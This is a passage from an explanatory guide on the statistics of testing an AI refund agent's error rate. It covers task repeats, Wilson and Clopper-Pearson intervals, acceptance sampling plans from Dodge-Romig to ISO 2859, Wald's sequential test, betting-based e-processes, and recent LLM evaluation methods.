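A new task always adds more information about the failure rate than another run of an old one, unless $\rho$ is zero. But it also costs more, because someone has to write the request and work out the right decision. If preparing a task costs $c$ times as much as one run, $n$ tasks with $K$ runs each cost $n(c+K)$ in units of one run. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

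$$(c+K)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right),$$

which is smallest at $K=\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$.

If a new task costs as much as 20 runs and $\rho$ is 0.78, the best number of runs per task is 2.4, and running each task twice instead of once saves only about 7% of the cost for the same precision. If $\rho$ is 0.30, the lowest value that Mustahsan and colleagues reported for agents with web search, the best number is about seven, and the cost falls by almost half. The retailer should therefore spend on new tasks if its agent mostly fails on the same requests, and on repeats if the agent is erratic and tasks are expensive. It also needs repeats if it has run out of suitable tasks or wants to know whether the agent is consistent.

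Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, can remove variation between runs without extra runs, but Miller advises against it unless the agent will also be used at that setting. His example uses true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance across questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run of each question stays the same, and repeats no longer reduce it.

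### Pass, fail or inconclusive

If the confidence interval includes the required success rate, the test hasn't settled whether the agent meets it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, gives one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

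In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. After 50 runs, the interval is 78.6% to 95.7%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 100 runs the lower limit is still only 82.6%. After 200 it is 85.1%, and the agent passes, though only on the one scenario that all the runs repeat. (Adding runs until the agent passes would require a sequential test.)

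The refund agent's required success rate is 99%. A test of 50 cases can't produce a pass, because even with no failures, the Wilson interval includes failure rates up to 7.1%. Two failures are enough for a fail, because the interval then starts at 1.1%, above the 1% allowed. But an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time meets the requirement and would still get a fail in 9% of such tests. Bhardwaj defines the significance level, here 5%, as the upper limit on the rate of such false alarms, and the Wilson interval doesn't guarantee that limit when the success rate is this close to 100%. With a Clopper-Pearson interval, two failures would be inconclusive.

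### Which cases to count

An interval also depends on the denominator, which should count only cases in which the error could have occurred. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often automatic checkers accept bad work from agents. They altered correct work to make 209 ruined versions and 62 that were still correct. The checkers accepted none of the ruined versions, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.8% for wrongful acceptance. The other 62 don't count towards this rate because a checker can't wrongly accept correct work. Including them would have lowered the limit to 1.4%.

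Pooling the 209 cases also hides a difference between two kinds of damage. Programs made 171 of the ruined versions, and language models made the other 38 after being told the purpose of the work but not how the checker tested it. The upper limit is 2.2% for the first set and 9.2% for the second. The second set contained no harmless changes, so Bhardwaj and colleagues list its rate of wrongful rejection as "not measured" instead of zero. The paper's abstract gives the pooled limit as 1.8%, but a later section quotes the abstract's figure as 8.97%, which is the Wilson limit for zero errors in 39 cases. That figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

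An earlier version of the test had a worse problem. Of 233 altered files, 84 got no verdict because the checkers reported that they couldn't run when the agent's work was empty or malformed. Leaving those files out of the denominator removed the hard cases and made the error rate look perfect.

The retailer could make the same mistakes. Suppose its policy forbids a refund in 200 of 1,000 test requests and the agent approves none of the 200. The rule of three gives an upper bound on wrongful approvals of 3/200, or 1.5% of the requests the agent should refuse. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 0.3%, which bounds wrongful approvals as a share of all requests and would badly understate how often a dishonest claim might succeed.

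The 1.8% upper limit is also weak because Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated it from the same altered files they had used to repair their checkers. When they tried a new kind of damage without changing the checkers further, removing a document's content but keeping its structure, the checkers accepted 14 of 60 damaged versions. The Wilson interval for that rate is 14.4% to 35.4%, far above the 1.8% limit.

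## Acceptance sampling: fixing both kinds of wrong decision in advance

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. The inspector draws $n$ items at random and accepts the batch if at most $c$ are defective. The pair $(n, c)$ is the sampling plan, and $c$ is its acceptance number. The 299-case test with no failures allowed is the plan (299, 0). It protects the retailer from bad agents, but it also rejects 78% of agents that get only 0.5% of decisions wrong. By choosing $n$ and $c$ together, the retailer can limit both the risk of accepting a bad agent and the risk of rejecting a good one before running any cases.

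### From telephone parts to an international standard

Acceptance sampling comes from the Bell telephone company in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) asked how little a factory could inspect and still protect its customers. The customer names the share of defective items that makes a batch unsatisfactory and the consumer's risk, which is the chance it will tolerate of accepting such a batch. Every acceptance number (the most defective items a sample can contain and still pass) has a sample size that meets these conditions, so Dodge and Romig chose between the plans by cost. A plan that often fails good batches is expensive, because someone has to inspect the rest of the batch each time a sample fails.

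*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives an example with batches of 1,000 items. The customer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the items are defective. In normal production, 0.45% of items are defective.

| Sample size | Defectives allowed | Chance that a normal batch fails | Average number inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
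| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection overall, because more than a quarter of normal batches fail it and must then be inspected in full. The plan that requires the least inspection overall samples 170 items and allows up to two defective items.

The US armed forces drew up their own tables during the Second World War. These became the military standard MIL-STD-105A in 1950, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, and the international standards body ISO adopted a later version as ISO 2859 in 1974. The Department of Defense cancelled its last version, MIL-STD-105E, in 1995, and EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995) lists the replacements. ISO still maintains a descendant, ISO 2859-1, whose current edition is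 *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). ISO recommends it for records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

### The operating characteristic curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance of acceptance at each true failure rate $p$. For an agent that runs once on each of $n$ randomly drawn cases, it is the binomial probability of at most $c$ failures:

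$$P_{\text{accept}}(p)=\sum_{x=0}^{c}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

For the plan (299, 0), only the term with $x=0$ remains, so the curve is $(1-p)^{299}$, which falls steeply from the start.

Suppose the retailer wants a plan that accepts an agent that fails 0.5% of the time at least 95% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time at most 5% of the time. For each acceptance number, the 2% condition sets a minimum number of cases and the 0.5% condition sets a maximum. With four failures allowed, the minimum is about 455 and the maximum about 395, so no test size works. With five allowed, 523 cases meet both conditions, which makes (523, 5) the smallest plan. The 0.5% agent then passes 95.03% of the time and the 2% agent 4.99%. With 522 cases, the 2% agent would pass slightly more than 5% of the time, and with 524, the 0.5% agent would pass only 94.99% of the time.

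| True failure rate | Chance of passing (299, 0) | Chance of passing (149, 0) | Chance of passing (523, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 47% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |

Testing 149 cases and allowing no failures gives the same protection against accepting an agent that fails 2% of the time as testing 523 cases and allowing up to five failures. The larger plan takes 374 more cases, but it raises an agent's chance of passing from 47% to 95% if its true failure rate is 0.5%.

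However, (523, 5) doesn't establish the retailer's 1% target. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time passes more often than not, and a pass gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2%. To cut the 1% agent's chance of passing to 5% while still accepting the 0.5% agent 95% of the time, the retailer would need about 3,140 cases with up to 22 failures. At five minutes per case, grading would take about 260 hours instead of 44. The size of the test depends mostly on how far apart the good and bad rates are, which is why 628 cases were enough for an agent with a 0.1% failure rate.

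Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, rejects fixing both risks, usually at round numbers, without regard to the size of the batch and other features of the situation. His objection also applies to agents. Over 1,000 requests, an agent with a 2% error rate makes about 15 more wrong decisions than one with a 0.5% error rate, and preventing them may not be worth 44 hours of grading. Over a million requests, it makes 15,000 more, and a 5% risk of approving the worse agent may be far too high.

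### Why a table can favour the producer

The military and ISO tables start from the acceptable quality level, or AQL. The previous edition of the ISO standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), renames it the acceptance quality limit and defines it as the worst tolerable average quality over a continuing series of batches. For a batch considered on its own, the limiting quality is the level that should have only a low chance of acceptance. In the 523-case plan, 0.5% serves as the AQL and 2% is the limiting quality.

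A retailer that looks up an AQL of 1% because its target is 1% would get a plan designed to accept agents at that limit. ISO designs normal inspection to give the producer a high chance of acceptance when average quality is better than the AQL. The plan (125, 3), for example, accepts an agent with a 1% failure rate 96% of the time, as a producer would want, but it also accepts one with a 2% failure rate 76% of the time.

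A stricter AQL doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) lists 125 items as the smallest sample for an AQL of 0.10%, with no defectives allowed. An agent with a failure rate of 1%, ten times the AQL, still has a 28% chance of passing.

Both standards warn about this. For a batch that isn't part of a series, they tell the user to consult the operating characteristic curves and find a plan with enough protection. The 2026 edition no longer prints a curve for each plan but explains how to construct one. For a one-off decision to approve an agent, the retailer should choose the limiting quality first and then do that calculation.

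### Switching rules and zero-acceptance plans

AQL tables protect the consumer mainly through switching rules, which adjust inspection as results come in. Under MIL-STD-105E, inspection starts at the normal level. If two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection, which makes acceptance harder. The inspector returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the producer has fixed the cause.

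A producer can move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples, after ten batches in a row are accepted, if those samples contained few enough defectives and production is steady. One rejected batch ends reduced inspection. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds skip-lot inspection, which leaves randomly chosen batches uninspected when quality has been consistently good.

Tightened inspection guards against a decline in quality, and reduced inspection cuts the work of repeatedly checking a reliable producer. Suppose the retailer audits 125 decisions a day and allows no failures. An agent that fails on 1% of decisions has a 28% chance of passing on any one day, but a 97% chance of failing at least two of the first five daily audits and triggering tightened inspection. A retailer that uses the same plan only once, to approve the agent, has a 28% chance of approving it. ISO's 1999 edition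 therefore states that the AQL has meaning only together with rules for switching and for stopping.

Zero-acceptance plans, such as those in MIL-STD-1916, one of the replacements for MIL-STD-105E, always set $c=0$. They avoid suggesting that a few defects are permissible, and the buyer never has to accept a batch in which the inspector has just found one. They also need the smallest sample for a given consumer's risk, but the (149, 0) column above shows how often they reject good agents. A retailer might use one for a rare and serious error, such as paying a refund into the wrong person's account, and allow a few failures for ordinary mistakes. For critical defects, ISO also lets the buyer insist on inspecting every item, since a sample without defects doesn't prove that the batch has none.

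### A day's decisions and tomorrow's

A factory batch is finite and already made, so an inspector who checks every item will know the share of defective items exactly. An agent, however, will keep handling new requests. If the retailer checks all 1,000 decisions from one day and finds five wrong, the failure rate for that day is exactly 0.5%, but the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for future decisions is 1.05%, just above the target.

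Dodge and Romig calculated the consumer's risk for a finite batch, because the customer receives that batch. For the producer's risk, they treated the sample as a draw from an endless process running at its usual quality. Approving an agent for future work is also a decision about a process, so it requires the binomial distribution.

Acceptance sampling fits an audit of finished decisions much better. If a batch of $N$ decisions contains $D$ wrong ones and an auditor draws $n$ without replacement, the number of wrong decisions in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution:

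$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{D}{x}\binom{N-D}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Each decision the auditor checks leaves one fewer unchecked, so a finite batch needs a smaller sample than an endless process. These are the sample sizes that show, with 95% confidence and no wrong decisions found, that less than 1% of the batch is wrong:

| Decisions in the batch | Decisions to check |
|---|---|
| 300 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
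| 10,000 | 294 |
| No limit | 299 |

Accounting for the batch's finite size makes the required sample much smaller only when the sample is a substantial part of the batch. For a retailer with 10,000 refund decisions a day, the binomial formula gives nearly the same sample size.

An audit also gives the retailer a chance to repair the damage. In Dodge and Romig's procedure, a failed sample leads to a full inspection of the batch and the correction of every defect. Suppose the retailer audits 258 of each day's 1,000 decisions and, after any failure, rechecks all the rest. If the agent's failure rate is $p$, the average share of wrong decisions that remain is

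$$p(1-p)^{258}\times\frac{742}{1000}.$$

The average rate of mistakes left after rechecking is never more than about 0.11%, however bad the agent is, because a good agent makes few mistakes and a bad one fails the audit so often that people recheck nearly everything. The worst case is an agent with a failure rate of about 0.4%, which fails the audit on 63% of days. Dodge and Romig call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

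The guarantee comes from people correcting the agent's work, so the retailer has to hold the payments until the audit is finished. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor never overlooks a mistake. An auditor who misses half the wrong decisions will pass many more bad batches and leave errors behind even after a full check.

### What counts as a new batch

Dodge and Romig advise against mixing items in one batch if changes in materials or methods are likely to make them differ in quality. ISO's 2026 edition applies to one producer with one production process, and a producer with several processes has to treat each separately. For an agent, the process includes the model, the prompt and the tools, so the retailer should close the current batch whenever one of them changes, even in the middle of the day.

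Suppose someone rewrites the prompt after the agent has made 900 of the day's 1,000 decisions. The old version made no mistakes, and the new one gets 5% of decisions wrong. That makes five wrong decisions for the day, a rate of 0.5%, and the audit should ideally accept a batch that good. But the rate will be 5% tomorrow, when the new version makes all the decisions. In a sample of 258 of today's decisions, only about 26 come from the new version.

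A change should also reset the switching rules. Ten accepted batches from the old version don't justify reduced inspection of the new one, because the rules allow reduced inspection only for a steady process. The retailer can keep the old results, but it should start the new version on at least normal inspection, and test it before release if the change could affect many decisions. An outside supplier may change the model without notice, so the retailer should record the model version with every decision and treat a gap in that record as a possible change.

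The requests can also change, as they do after Christmas. Daily batches at least keep the seasons separate instead of averaging them, as a batch covering several months would.

### Audits of AI outputs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who use language models to sort scientific papers have the same problem as the retailer's auditor: more finished decisions than they have time to check. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a sample of 368 sources from a collection of 8,482, which the researchers and a language model both judged. The positive percent agreement between the model's votes and theirs was 96%. They chose the sample size to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, assuming a proportion of 50%, where the margin is widest. That calculation doesn't give an acceptance number, so a retailer that checked 368 decisions would still have to choose how many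 wrong ones to allow. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, it could allow none. According to NIST, acceptance sampling is for deciding about a batch, not for estimating its quality.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a batch audit. It froze the output of a screening process and then examined 200 of the 980,323 records that one stage had left out. None belonged in the collection. If those 200 were a simple random sample, the upper confidence bound on the share wrongly left out would be 1.5%, so the process could still have missed as many as 14,600 relevant papers. The sample took equal numbers from each year, so an exact bound would need weights. Of 100 records checked from the 25,079 whose abstracts had left the matter undecided, one belonged. A sampling plan would also have specified beforehand how many such mistakes would require redoing the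 screening.

Some proposals fix the acceptable error in advance without using an $(n, c)$ plan. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) is about language models that grade other models' answers. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and the method finds how certain the grader must be for its verdict to count and leaves the less certain cases for human review. The retailer could similarly let its agent decide only the clearer requests, though a bound on the error rate for those decisions would not cover the requests it passed to a clerk. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that businesses write acceptance criteria before development starts.

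The cost of human graders limits all of these audits. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a language model rate every output and experts rate a chosen subset, and gives a formula for how many expert ratings the study needs. The better the model's ratings predict the experts', the fewer expert ratings are needed. This could save many hours in a daily refund audit. However, the number of failures the model reports can't simply replace $X$ in the acceptance formulas, which assume the grader makes no mistakes.

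Even with perfect grading, a fixed plan can waste effort. If six of the first 100 cases fail under the plan (523, 5), the agent will be rejected whatever happens in the other 423. Sequential tests use the results as they arrive, so they can stop early to either accept or reject the agent.

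## Sequential tests: stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

A sequential test can save the retailer a lot of grading, because very good and very bad agents can usually be identified early. But the stopping limits have to account for checking the results repeatedly. A retailer that reruns an ordinary test as results come in and stops at the first good result will approve too many bad agents.

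### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the retailer recalculates the 95% upper bound after every request and approves the agent the first time the bound drops to 1%. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time can then pass at run 299 with no failures, at run 473 with one, and so on. The second chance to pass raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 7.6%. By run 1,049, which allows five failures, the risk is 12.8%. It keeps rising, and with unlimited testing the agent is certain to pass eventually.

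Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1940s, and that one of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice remains common. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A researcher who later disowned her study recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way. She had seen this as a way to save money, and a retailer that pays clerks to grade refund decisions has the same motive.

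In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated 10,000 comparisons of two equally good systems. Each simulation calculated an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of results and stopped as soon as the interval indicated that the first system was better. This false conclusion occurred in 16.38% of the simulations, whereas a single planned look would have produced it in 2.5%.

### Wald's test

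*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test, the classic method for stopping a test as soon as the evidence is enough.

The retailer names a good failure rate and a bad one, say 0.5% and 2%, and keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is for a 2% agent than for a 0.5% agent:

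$$\text{failure: }\ln\frac{0.02}{0.005}=+1.386,\qquad \text{success: }\ln\frac{0.98}{0.995}=-0.0152.$$

With both risks set at 5%, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The retailer rejects the agent if the score reaches +2.944, approves it if the score reaches −2.944, and otherwise runs another case. At the lower limit, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time is 19 times as likely to produce the observed results as one that fails 2% of the time.

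An agent with no failures passes after 194 runs. Each failure requires about 91 more clean runs, so an agent with one failure passes at run 287 and an agent with two passes at run 379. The test rejects an agent that fails three times within the first 82 runs or four times within the first 175.

For an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, the score falls by an average of 0.00818 per run. Wald's approximation divides the average distance to the limits by this amount, giving 2.65/0.00818, or about 324 runs. The exact average is about 336, because a failure can carry the score well past the upper limit and the approximation leaves that out. The fixed plan from the previous section, which allows up to five failures in 523 cases, takes all 523 runs unless the retailer abandons it early.

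| True failure rate | Chance of passing Wald's test | Average number of runs | Chance of passing the 523-case plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 336 | 95% |
| 1% | 62% | 480 | 58% |
| 2% | 5% | 245 | 5% |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average. The proof applies only if the agent's true failure rate is exactly one of the two named rates. The test takes longest when the true rate is between them.

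### The indifference zone and truncation

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) has the investigator choose two values, such as percentages of cases, and an acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each. The range between the two values is the indifference zone. By choosing failure rates of 0.5% and 2%, the retailer accepts that an agent in between may get either verdict. If it can't tolerate approving an agent that fails 1.5% of the time, it has picked the wrong zone. A narrower zone makes the test longer, because each result then provides less evidence about which of the two rates is right.

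When an agent's failure rate is in the middle of the zone, the score can stay between the limits for a long time. About a third of tests on an agent that fails 1% of the time are still undecided after 523 runs, and no number of runs guarantees a decision. That is awkward for a retailer with a fixed number of test cases and a launch date.

The usual remedy is truncation, which sets a last run at which the retailer must decide. Suppose it stops at run 523 and approves any undecided agent with at most five failures. A 2% agent's chance of passing then rises from about 5% to 6.9%, because some agents that would have been rejected a little later are now approved. The chance of rejecting a 0.5% agent rises from 3.1% to 5.4%. Allowing only four failures at the cut-off brings the first risk back to 5.0% but raises the second to about 10%. A later cut-off changes both risks less. The retailer must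 choose the cut-off before the test and include it when calculating the risks.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test lets the retailer stop early, but only according to a rule fixed in advance. In practice, the budget may run out, or a manager may ask for another 200 cases because the result looks close. Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee no matter how often someone checks the data or why testing stops.

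Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods as betting. The retailer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the agent fails at least 1% of the time. The odds have to be fair if the failure rate is exactly 1%, so that nobody can expect to profit when the claim is true. One such bet suits an agent that fails 0.2% of the time. It multiplies the retailer's money by 0.998/0.99, or 1.0081, after each success and by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, after each failure. At a 1% failure rate, the average multiplier is

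$$0.99\times1.0081+0.01\times0.2=1.$$

If the agent fails more often than the threshold rate, the bet loses money on average, so the same bet tests every unacceptable rate at once. If the agent fails rarely enough, the money tends to grow, and the amount measures the evidence against the claim that the agent's failure rate is unacceptable.

After 100 clean runs the retailer has 2.24 units. A failure on the next run cuts that to 0.45, and the retailer then needs 200 more clean runs to get back to 2.24. The retailer has to set the stake for each run before the result is known, but can change it based on earlier results.

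Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a lucky streak can mislead. If $W_t$ is the money after $t$ runs and the claim is true, then

$$P\left(\sup_t W_t\ge\frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha.$$

Someone who starts a fair game with one unit has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. The retailer can therefore check its total after every run and approve the agent as soon as the total reaches 20 units, and the consumer's risk is still at most 5%. Such a running total is called an e-process. It is never negative, and as long as the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point. The "e" stands for both evidence and expectation.

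Wald's score is the same kind of bet on a logarithmic scale. The zero-failure test is one too. If the retailer stakes everything on success each time, every clean run multiplies its money by 1/0.99, and it reaches 20 units after exactly 299 runs. A single failure leaves it with nothing, and no later evidence can change that. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. The more cautious bet survives failures but takes longer:

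| Failures so far | Runs needed with a plan fixed in advance | Runs needed with the 0.2% bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

In the middle column, the retailer must choose one row before the test and stay with it, while in the last column it can move down a row whenever the agent fails. An agent with a 0.2% failure rate will eventually pass the betting test, after about 620 runs on average. The smallest fixed plan that passes such an agent at least 95% of the time needs 913 cases and allows four failures.

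The bet works best if the retailer has guessed the agent's failure rate correctly. If the agent fails in 0.5% of runs, a bet designed for 0.2% earns almost nothing. The retailer can hedge by putting half its starting money on the 0.2% bet and half on a similar bet designed for 0.5%. It then needs 429 clean runs instead of 373, but it has a good chance of approving an agent with either failure rate.

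Unlike Wald's test, this one has no limit for rejecting an agent. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the retailer's money may keep shrinking indefinitely. Giving up never increases the consumer's risk, so the retailer can decide when to do so based on cost alone.

Multiplying the results of separate tests also combines their evidence. If the supplier's test of an agent ends with 6 units and the retailer's independent test of the same version ends with 4, the retailer can report 24. This works only if both tests bet against the same claim and the retailer doesn't leave out a third test that lost money.

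### Confidence sequences and the price of stopping freely

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true failure rate. For an ordinary 95% interval, the guarantee holds only at one sample size chosen in advance.

To construct the interval, the retailer places a separate bet against every possible failure rate. After each run, the interval contains every rate whose bet has not yet grown to 20 units. The true rate drops out only if the bet against it reaches 20 units, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

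The earlier result of four failures in 1,000 runs gives a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.11% to 1.02%. To build a confidence sequence, the retailer can spread its stake across all failure rates using the Beta(½, ½) weights used in the Jeffreys interval. After the same 1,000 runs, the sequence gives an interval of 0.03% to 1.62%, about 1.7 times as wide. The weights here only divide the stake and don't express a belief about the agent. A poor choice of weights widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

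The extra width keeps the interval valid even if the retailer has looked at all 999 earlier intervals and goes on testing afterwards. A retailer that is sure it will test exactly 1,000 cases and look only once gains nothing from the extra width and should use the ordinary interval.

Early stopping also distorts the measured failure rate. An agent that passes Wald's test after 194 clean runs has a measured rate of zero, partly because the retailer stopped before any failure occurred. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5%, but it assumes the retailer planned 194 runs from the start. Wald's test supports only the claim that the rate is below 2%.

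### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, mostly to estimate a score with fewer graded answers. *CELEUS* (2026) starts from a large pool of questions and stops when the 95% interval for a model's error rate is five percentage points wide. A much smaller language model helps guess the result on every ungraded question. At each step the method picks a question, preferring ones where the guess is likely to be wrong, has it graded, and calculates

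$$\frac{\text{known results}+\text{guesses for the rest}}{N}+\frac{\text{new result}-\text{its guess}}{N\,q},$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool and $q$ is the probability with which it picked that question. The second term corrects the guesses. Dividing by $q$ makes up for the questions that the method rarely picks, so the estimate is right on average even if the small model guesses badly. Bad guesses only make it noisier, which delays the stop.

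| Test | Questions in the pool | Graded with simple random sampling | Graded with *CELEUS* but no guesses or preferences | Graded with full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of a text) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needs 54% to 62% less grading than an existing e-process method that samples at random. Without the small model, it still achieves more than half of that saving on all three tests, because it never grades a question twice and keeps a running account of the whole pool.

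*CELEUS* also shows that stopping early can make an interval unreliable. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups the questions as results come in and then uses the same results to calculate its interval. In a simulation designed to expose this weakness, its 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the e-process methods.

*CELEUS* would be less useful for the refund agent, because an interval five points wide is too wide to show whether a failure rate is below 1%. The method also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the requests it represents, and that margin depends only on the size of the pool. At the published settings, a pool of 1,000 requests adds 4.7 points on each side, even if the retailer grades every request. The pool would need about 22,000 requests to bring the margin below one point.

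The records of older models could replace the small model's guesses. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses them to predict which questions a new model will get right and to choose the most informative ones. In its preliminary experiments, all on synthetic data, no method of choosing questions was best in every case, and picking at random often did about as well as more sophisticated rules. One reason is that a rarely picked question has a small $q$, which can produce a very large correction, so the method has to place smaller bets throughout to avoid going bankrupt on such a question. The predictions are also less useful when the new model differs a lot from the old ones, as a refund agent might after a change of supplier.

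Asking for fewer guarantees can reduce the number of samples needed even more. Hait replayed two language models' published answers to MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, to see how many questions it takes to establish that the better model is ahead, when its lead is about ten percentage points. It took a median of 305 questions when they were sampled in the desired mix of subjects and one confidence sequence tracked the overall difference. It took 24,000 to 30,000 when each subject had its own confidence sequence and these were added up. The second method needs more questions because each of the 57 intervals rests on only a fraction of the data and has to be wider than usual so that all of them hold at once.

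Hait warns that the factor of 80 to 100 isn't universal. His method with separate intervals is deliberately simple, and a retailer that uses stratified sampling but needs only the overall rate could use a sharper one. The retailer should still decide at the start whether it needs a guarantee for each of its twelve categories or only for the agent as a whole.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a sequential test to a single run while the agent is still working. After each step, another model scores how well the run is going. The method divides how likely the scores so far are in runs that end in failure by how likely they are in runs that end in success, and raises an alarm if this ratio passes a threshold. Because the method estimates the ratio from past runs, Ville's limit may not hold, so it sets the threshold using a separate set of successful runs. Keeping false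 alarms below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs in that set, the same number as in a zero-failure test of a 5% target.

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, stopping the flagged runs cut the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by 16%. The share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, because some of the flagged runs would have succeeded. Simpler methods tested for comparison saved less than 2% of the tokens for a similar loss. For refunds, passing a flagged request to a clerk would make more sense than abandoning it. Such an alarm can prevent some wrong decisions, but it doesn't measure how often the agent makes them.

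### When the agent or the requests change

The retailer can stop the test at any time, but should go back to one unit whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change. Suppose an agent completes 300 clean runs, which brings the retailer's money to 11.2 units with the 0.2% bet, and someone then rewrites the prompt. If the retailer keeps the 11.2 units and the new version fails 3% of the time, it needs only 73 clean runs in a row to reach 20 units, and has an 11% chance of doing so. Starting from one unit, it would need 373 clean runs in a row, and its chance would be about one in 86,000. Reaching 20 units is evidence against the claim that the failure rate was at least 1% on every run so far, and the old version may have supplied most of that evidence.

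Changing traffic causes a similar problem, because an agent that passes in November can miss the target after Christmas if the requests change. *CELEUS* assumes that the model stays fixed and that the pool is a random sample of the requests of interest, and it leaves shifting requests to future work. Sadhuka and colleagues' alarm requires that the successful runs used to set its limit resemble the ones it will monitor.

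The order of the cases matters more in a sequential test than in a fixed one, even when the overall mix is right. If the test file lists the cases by category with disputed deliveries last, a good record on the other categories can end the test before the agent has seen a single dispute. Shuffling the cases prevents this. Slow grading has the same effect and is harder to notice. If a clerk can grade an unopened return in a minute but needs a week to investigate a disputed delivery, the first results come mostly from easy requests. The retailer should add results to the score in the order it drew the cases, and wait for the slow ones.

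## Separate thresholds for each category, and repeated attempts to pass

A random sample of 299 refund requests from an ordinary month contains about six disputed deliveries, too few to show whether the agent handles them well. An agent that gets 5% of disputed deliveries and 0.2% of other requests wrong has an overall failure rate of 0.3%, which meets the target despite the much higher rate for disputed deliveries. This agent has a 41% chance of deciding all 299 requests correctly.

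Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare averaging over tasks to describing a fluid as a smooth whole instead of molecule by molecule. The average shows the general pattern but loses the detail. They mention a benchmark on which no model was best in every business scenario, even though some led the overall ranking.

The retailer can protect every group of customers by applying the 1% target to each of the twelve categories. If all twelve meet it, the overall rate does too, whatever the mix of requests, including after Christmas. But each category then needs its own 299 clean cases, or 3,588 in all. At five minutes per case, grading takes 299 hours instead of 25.

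### When every category has to pass

Suppose the retailer approves the agent only if all twelve categories pass. Twelve tests with a 5% risk each might seem to need a correction, but they don't. The agent is unacceptable if at least one category, say category $k$, has a failure rate of 1% or more. Write $A_j$ for the event that category $j$ passes its test. Then

$$P(A_1\cap A_2\cap\dots\cap A_{12})\le P(A_k)\le 0.05.$$

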